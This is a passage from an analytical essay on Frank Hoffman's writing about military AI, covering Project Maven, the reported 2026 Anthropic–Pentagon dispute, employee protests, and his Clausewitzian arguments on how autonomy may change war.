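Project Maven continued without Google. Clarifai, a smaller AI company, was already working on it, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over the leading role. By 2026 Maven did far more than mark objects in drone footage. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's AI model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

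Hoffman's prediction of longer wars remains untested, because nobody denied the Pentagon AI, but he seems to have overestimated what a protest at one company could do. The Google employees had also warned that the military could find further uses for the technology once it had it. Maven's growth supports this warning, although the project used other companies' software.

Google returned to military work. In February 2025 it removed from its AI principles the pledge not to develop weapons. That July the Pentagon announced awards of $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Klare, 2026, *AI Goes to War*). Google's award was more than 13 times the higher estimate of its original Maven contract's value, which would not have surprised Olney. Start-up investors changed course too. In August 2024 Y Combinator, an early backer of Airbnb and Reddit, departed from its usual consumer companies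 and moved into defence (Fang, *Silicon Valley Goes To War*). Hoffman was right that the larger AI community wanted a share of the defence market.

Hoffman had also urged Microsoft's employees to "get on board", but many people in the industry still have not. Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear* covered a protest in February 2026, when more than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed another letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reported that workers at Amazon and Microsoft joined calls for their companies to refuse unrestricted military use.

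Some of these employees asked for much less than the Google protesters of 2018. The signatories of "We Will Not Be Divided" wanted limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Hoffman's complaint that objectors deny soldiers better tools is weaker against people who would allow most of those tools.

It has more force against a letter that about 600 Google employees sent to Sundar Pichai in April. They asked him to keep the company's AI out of classified military work, which would rule out much besides weapons and surveillance. SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026) quotes them as saying that their "proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses. Google still signed a new Pentagon contract, and Nolan judged in May that the employees had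 limited leverage. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned in October over the company's military contracts (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026).

### Anthropic's two limits

Unlike the protesters of 2018, Anthropic was willing to supply the military. It wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic agree to unrestricted use by 27 February 2026. The day before the deadline, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*). The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

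Two courts have disagreed about that decision. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

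Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, reported that seventeen former officials from both parties urged the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

Hoffman does not appear to have commented on the dispute, and his label fits Anthropic badly, since Anthropic is a company rather than a minority of employees and American forces used its model in a war. Like Hoffman's targets, though, Anthropic would not leave the ethical limits to Pentagon policy. But Hoffman defended that policy believing that it required a human to decide when to use lethal force, so Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was roughly what he thought the Pentagon had already promised.

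Some people with long experience of military AI took Anthropic's side. Jack Shanahan, who led Maven during the Google revolt, wrote that people might expect him to back the Pentagon, but that he was sympathetic to Anthropic's position, "more so than I was to Google's in 2018". Fortune (2026) reported that he called the company's limits "reasonable". Horowitz said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that he had "no problem" with Anthropic's position, but he objected to the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" because nobody knows what it means.

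The best argument against Anthropic is the one Nadella made in 2019, that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to defend a democracy. Commanders also have good reason to worry about a supplier that can alter a model their operations depend on. Neither point makes the company hypocritical, since it kept to its stated limits even though doing so hurt it somewhat.

Polls partly support each side. In a Morning Consult poll of 1,976 American adults, reported in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 67 percent said that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on the use of their AI. This counts against Hoffman's suggestion that the public would rather leave such matters to the military. There is more support for his argument from rivalry. Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons by 48 to 39 percent in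 a Gallup poll, but Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that their opinions changed once they believed another country was working on such weapons.

Two of Hoffman's other expectations have held up less well. He warned the AI community of a backlash if it helped the Chinese military but not the Pentagon, but in 2026 the government punished a company that was already helping the Pentagon. He also wrote that American policy was "properly oriented" towards preventing a headlong rush into autonomy. On 30 September 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command. The new command can still follow the old rules on human judgment. But the Pentagon's leaders now want to adopt autonomous systems faster, while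 the officials Hoffman praised in 2019 were trying to avoid a rush.

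## How does the essay fit with Hoffman's academic articles?

Hoffman uses the phrase "7th Military Revolution" in the essay with little explanation. It comes from his article *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?*, published in the winter of 2017–18 in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. In the article, he sets aside the ethics of autonomous weapons and asks how autonomy would affect war itself. His answer includes several dangers that he leaves out of the essay.

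### The seventh military revolution

The historians MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray used "military revolution" in 2001 for upheavals that transform states and societies as well as armies. John Morris, an Army officer and historian, explains in the Modern War Institute's *On the Precipice of a New Era of Warfare* that they distinguished these from "revolutions in military affairs", which are clusters of new tactics, technology, doctrine or organisation that stay within the military sphere. Knox and Murray counted five military revolutions. Hoffman lists seven:

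1. The Westphalian state system of the seventeenth century, with taxes and banks to pay for wars and professional armies to fight them.
2. The French Revolution, with mass conscription.
3. The Industrial Revolution, with mass production.
4. The two world wars, with tanks, bombers, aircraft carriers and tactics that combined different arms.
5. Nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles.
6. The information revolution, with global communications, imagery and networked command.
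7. The autonomous revolution, with autonomous weapons, swarms of robotic vehicles, self-organising defences and machine learning.

Hoffman says that Knox and Murray had already alluded to the sixth military revolution, so his main addition is the seventh. He expects it to combine industrial-age machinery with information-age computing.

Historians disagree on how many military revolutions there have been. Murray's 2021 *Thoughts on RMAs and the Rise of the West* still listed only five. The fifth began towards the end of the Second World War, covers science, information technology and communications, and is still under way, so autonomy might be part of it. Murray also observed that few participants in earlier revolutions had any sense of the larger picture. That is awkward for Hoffman, who forecasts a military revolution even though he defines such revolutions as "uncontrollable, unpredictable,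 and unforeseeable."

If nobody can control a military revolution, as the definition implies, Google's employees could not have stopped this one. At most they could have influenced which countries were ready for it, which is what Hoffman worries about.

### The nature of war and Clausewitz's trinity

Military writers commonly distinguish war's nature, which is what war always is, from its character, which is how people fight in a given age. Hoffman describes war's nature as violent, contested between opposing wills, and driven by politics. That nature would change if organised violence no longer served any political purpose. War's character changes with technology, law and culture, for example when a drone replaces a scout.

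Many strategists think AI cannot change the nature of war. Murray, for one, holds that no amount of computing power can anticipate how an enemy will adapt. Robert Work, who set up Project Maven, said in 2017 that he was starting to believe "very, very deeply" that AI would change war's nature. Hoffman's position lies between theirs. He thinks the basic elements of war will persist, but their strength and their effect on one another can change.

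To work out how, he uses the "trinity" of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer whose *On War* remains the standard theoretical work on the subject. Clausewitz saw three forces in every war: passion (hatred and enmity); chance, which leaves room for the commander's creativity; and reason, in the form of policy. He associated passion mainly with the people, chance with the commander and army, and reason with the government. A theory of war, he wrote, should stay balanced among these forces like an object suspended between three magnets.

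Hoffman expects AI to inflame passion in some ways and dampen it in others. Governments could use automated, personalised messages to stir up or subdue their own population or an enemy's. But if robots do most of the fighting, citizens may lose interest in the war and in the armed forces. Leaders would then find it easier to fight and prolong "cabinet wars", in which few core national interests are at stake, since they would be keeping the nation's "sons and daughters out of harm's way". Hoffman sees a possible check on this, because the public may come to regard sending humans into combat as a failure of policy. He also fears that soldiers who face little danger will lose their identity as a profession with a special social responsibility.

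As for chance, machines do not get tired or frightened, so some common battlefield errors should become rarer. Hoffman expects new ones to appear as machines break down, algorithms degrade, systems learn unintended behaviour and enemies tamper with databases. He also predicts a change in what Clausewitz called *coup d'oeil*, a commander's ability to recognise at a glance a truth that others would miss or find only after long study. Clausewitz thought no set of formulas could produce it. Hoffman foresees a "cyber d'oeil", software that draws on large amounts of data to support the commander's intuition but would rarely replace it entirely.

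In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Hunter and Bowen (2023) repeatedly cite Hoffman's article in their case against "military AI optimists". They argue that command requires abduction (inferring the best explanation from incomplete evidence), while machine learning relies on induction (generalising from past cases). A commander who sees the enemy do something new has to guess why, and records of old battles may not help. Hunter and Bowen conclude that more data or computing power can't solve the problem. That was a bold claim in 2023 and is harder to defend now that AI systems do original work on unfamiliar problems. It also counts only partly against Hoffman, because he expected people and machines to make decisions together.

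Hoffman's findings on reason are the most troubling. Unmanned precision weapons may make leaders readier to go to war, because war seems to risk few casualties and little political damage. Once a war has started, it may move too fast for those leaders to direct. Cyber attacks and hypersonic missiles leave so little time to respond that governments may have to authorise responses in advance, and Hoffman asks whether they would in effect be handing political direction to machines. He adds that political control may weaken if self-learning robots act independently.

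Hoffman concludes both that autonomy "will change the nature of war in several ways" and that war's essence as politically directed violence will endure. These statements are compatible if "nature" includes the relative strength of the three forces and "essence" means only that all three are present. But he doesn't make that distinction clearly, and a reader could quote him to argue either that war's nature changes or that it doesn't.

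### AI as a new element in war

Hoffman went further in *Squaring Clausewitz's Trinity in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, an article published in the journal Orbis in January 2019, two months before the essay. In the abstract, he writes that war's nature is "largely enduring, but it is not immutable", and that AI will bring "a new source of rationalism" into war. He suggests that decades from now this source of calculation and genius "may well deserve recognition as a new element in war". The title is presumably a pun, since a fourth element would turn the trinity into a square.

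AI probably would not simply strengthen the element of reason in Clausewitz's trinity, because reason there means policy, a government's judgement of what the war is for. Software that could plan a campaign would do the calculation but would not supply that purpose. It would also do some of the work that Clausewitz assigned to the commander's genius, so it does not fit neatly under either reason or genius.

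Two other scholars have considered similar possibilities, though not in reply to Hoffman. *Strategic Theory and Clausewitz's Trinitarian Test* (Milevski, 2026) defends the trinity as a standard that any good theory of strategy must meet, and names only one development that might upset it, an AI capable of doing strategy. *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* (Compagnoni, 2023) imagines a conscious machine far more intelligent than any human. Such a machine would face almost no friction, so chance might stop mattering. Passion might be the only element of the trinity sure to survive, perhaps as the machine's fear for its own existence. Hoffman expects almost the opposite, that friction will last as long as war does. For existing systems, his forecast is the safer one, because enemies can attack their data and software.

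### What the essay leaves out

In the essay, Hoffman keeps the name of the seventh revolution and the prediction that countries which use autonomy well will gain an advantage. He drops Clausewitz, and with him nearly all the political dangers. The essay does not mention Hoffman's view that autonomy might make wars easier to start, weaken the public's ties to its armed forces or loosen political control.

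These omissions affect the argument. Hoffman tells the techno-moralists to consider "what the costs to society may be" if the Pentagon goes without AI, but he had already identified harms to society if the Pentagon gets it. An engineer deciding whether to work on Maven would need to weigh both.

The essay and the Parameters article differ most sharply on the length of wars. In the article, Hoffman writes that long wars become easier to sustain if fewer people die in them. In the essay, he writes that without AI the likely result is "protracted conflicts". Both claims can be true, because wars go on for different reasons. If a country keeps fighting because it can't win, AI might help it win sooner. But AI might also make it more common for a country to keep fighting because the war harms its own citizens so little that nobody insists on ending it.

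Which effect matters more will depend on the war. Against an army that AI can help to defeat quickly, the essay's prediction is plausible. Against insurgents who can scatter and wait, better weapons may not bring victory, and low casualties may remove the pressure to leave. The essay's example is Syria, where the United States had few troops and most Americans paid little attention. That conflict looks more like the cabinet wars of the Parameters article than a war that better software would have ended. Even if AI shortened each war, a country that started more of them might spend more years fighting.

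Both predictions also assume that machines can take on much of the danger soldiers now face. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay in the Texas National Security Review, warns against using unmanned weapons to justify deep troop cuts, because a war's actual losses may then come as a shock. If machines replace fewer soldiers than their advocates expect, AI will save fewer American lives than Hoffman hopes in the essay. It will also do less to make long wars bearable, the effect he feared in Parameters.

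### Human judgment at machine speed

Hoffman's praise for the Pentagon's policy on human judgment is also more confident than his earlier statements on the subject. On 4 November 2018 he gave a talk at the US Military Academy at West Point, later published as *Healthy Skepticism about the Future of Disruptive Technology and Modern War*. He repeated much of the Parameters article and asked whether a "man on the loop" was "a nice ethical artifact that is fatal in future contests". A person "on the loop" watches a machine that acts by itself and can stop it, whereas a person "in the loop" must approve an attack before the machine carries it out.

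He did not answer the question. Four months later, in the essay, he called the Pentagon's policy "both sound and quite limiting", believing that it required a human to decide when to use lethal force. But waiting for a human decision is slower than letting a machine act under supervision. If supervision alone might be fatal, the rule he thought he was praising would be even more dangerous for the soldiers he accused the techno-moralists of endangering.

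Part of the answer may lie in *Winter Isn't Coming, but HAL's Grandkids Are*, Hoffman's May 2018 review of *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons by Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official. Hoffman noted that the operator of a ship's air defences may be "on the loop" in name only, because a swarm attacks too fast for a human to respond. The Pentagon's directive allowed such defences, so a commander could let machines respond at their own speed there and still insist on human decisions elsewhere. Hoffman also asked whether the rules should differ between offensive and defensive systems, and between killing people and destroying machines, questions he treats as largely settled in the essay.

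The review is also an early source for the essay's main complaint. Hoffman thought Scharre had emphasised caution "at the expense of opportunity costs that might enhance our security", and asked what would happen if a state with "no qualms with winning at any cost" gained superiority in AI. The essay's argument about "less constrained competitors" is much the same. In the review, though, he also asked whether people should build machines that make inherently moral decisions, whether or not they can.

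That is close to what many opponents of autonomous weapons ask. Hoffman plainly understood that a reasonable person could hesitate for moral reasons. He criticised Scharre's caution but still highly recommended the book. He was much less generous to the engineers, although their refusal involved the kind of missed opportunity he had seen in Scharre's advice.

The debate about human control has since extended to decisions made before the moment of firing. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that human approval of a particular AI-proposed strike comes too late, because algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. On that view, even a rule requiring human approval of each attack would leave many of the important choices to software.

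### Does war's nature really change?

Hoffman's claim that autonomy will alter war's nature depends on how one reads Clausewitz. Antulio Echevarria, who edited *Parameters* when it published Hoffman's article, had defended a bolder view a few months earlier in *War's Changing Character and Varying Nature* (2017). He argues that Clausewitz himself thought the nature of war could change, and that sometimes it changes entirely.

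His main example is the French Revolution. Clausewitz thought that eighteenth-century governments fought their wars without the people, cautiously and for small stakes. Then whole nations joined in, and Napoleon could pursue something closer to conquest than to bargaining. Echevarria thinks this is unfair to the earlier period, since the Seven Years' War bankrupted nearly every major state that fought in it. But the example still shows what a change in war's nature might look like, and it fits Hoffman's cabinet wars well. If the French Revolution changed war's nature by involving the people, robots that let governments fight without them could change it back. Hoffman could have used Echevarria to support a stronger conclusion.

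Hoffman and Echevarria differ over method. Hoffman treats the link between the three forces and the people, the army and the government as secondary, while Echevarria thinks it is a mistake to separate them. Yet Hoffman's most interesting findings are about citizens losing touch with their army and politicians losing control of events, so in practice he does much of what Echevarria recommends.

Emile Simpson's article, published beside Hoffman's in *Parameters Winter 2017*, raises a different difficulty. Simpson argues that, for Clausewitz, war's nature was its abstract logic, which drives each side to extremes, and not the trinity, which describes the forces that moderate this logic in real wars. If Simpson is right, Hoffman has shown how AI may change real wars but not that it changes their nature in Clausewitz's sense. Hoffman's warnings would still hold, because a war that is too easy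 to start is just as dangerous either way.

In the summer of 2019, two issues after Hoffman's article, Orbis published *Clausewitzian Alchemy and the Modern Character of War*. In it, Garard and Friedman (2019) hold that war's nature is not changing, "but rather the dominant relationships between the components of its nature". Their abstract mentions neither Hoffman nor AI, although this claim sounds like a rebuttal of him. The changes they mean are the collapse of warfare, the intersection of strategy and politics, and the atomisation of political power. Hoffman also thinks the relationships between the elements are changing, but he counts this as a change in war's nature. The real disagreement would be over his suggestion that AI might one day become an element itself, which would add a component as well as rearrange the existing ones.

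### Hoffman's articles of 2026

Hoffman returned to these subjects in two articles for Futura Doctrina, a newsletter by the military writer Mick Ryan. In 2017 he had written that "deep-learning AI" was at least a decade away, an odd estimate even then, because the Maven team was already training a neural network. In *AI and Critical Thinking* (11 February 2026), he wrote that AI was "now delivering impactful results in wartime operations", particularly in intelligence and targeting. He expected language models to help staffs compare plans, warn commanders when an assumption no longer held, and challenge groupthink in organisations where people defer to rank.

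In 2019 he feared that engineers would keep AI from the armed forces, but now he fears that officers will rely on it too much. He cites research by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, and a small study at MIT, suggesting that people who use AI chatbots may think less critically, though he admits that the evidence of harm is not conclusive. Students who depend on such tools could become officers with "flabby thinking", less able to question a machine's output. In the Parameters article he had expected AI to free commanders from menial work so that they could think more creatively. He still hopes it will, provided that officers have the right education.

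Hoffman wants the human commander to "remain the dominant partner", but this does not answer his West Point question about whether humans can keep up. According to an article in War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, the speed of AI-enabled systems will probably cancel whatever modest advantages people have in making decisions, and overloaded commanders will resort to shortcuts such as bundling decisions together. Such a commander might be only nominally the dominant partner.

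In the second article, *The Pentagonian Test*, published on 25 June, Hoffman proposes adding technology and economics to the trinity of passion, chance and reason, making five forces that all act on one another. Clausewitz lived before large-scale industry, when most military technology was changing slowly, and he even said that weapons were not essential to the idea of fighting. Hoffman thinks a theory that ignores how states pay for wars and produce the means to fight them is as useless as one that leaves out passion or policy.

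This differs from his suggestion in Orbis, where the possible new element was machine reasoning and lay decades in the future. The elements he adds in 2026 are material and apply to wars of any period. Three months earlier, Milevski had given a reason to resist such additions: a more complete theory may lose the trinity's simplicity. Hoffman's version does make his quarrel with Silicon Valley easier to understand. Clausewitz's three forces leave no obvious place for a company that can supply or withhold a technology the army wants, but technology and economics together describe its position rather well.
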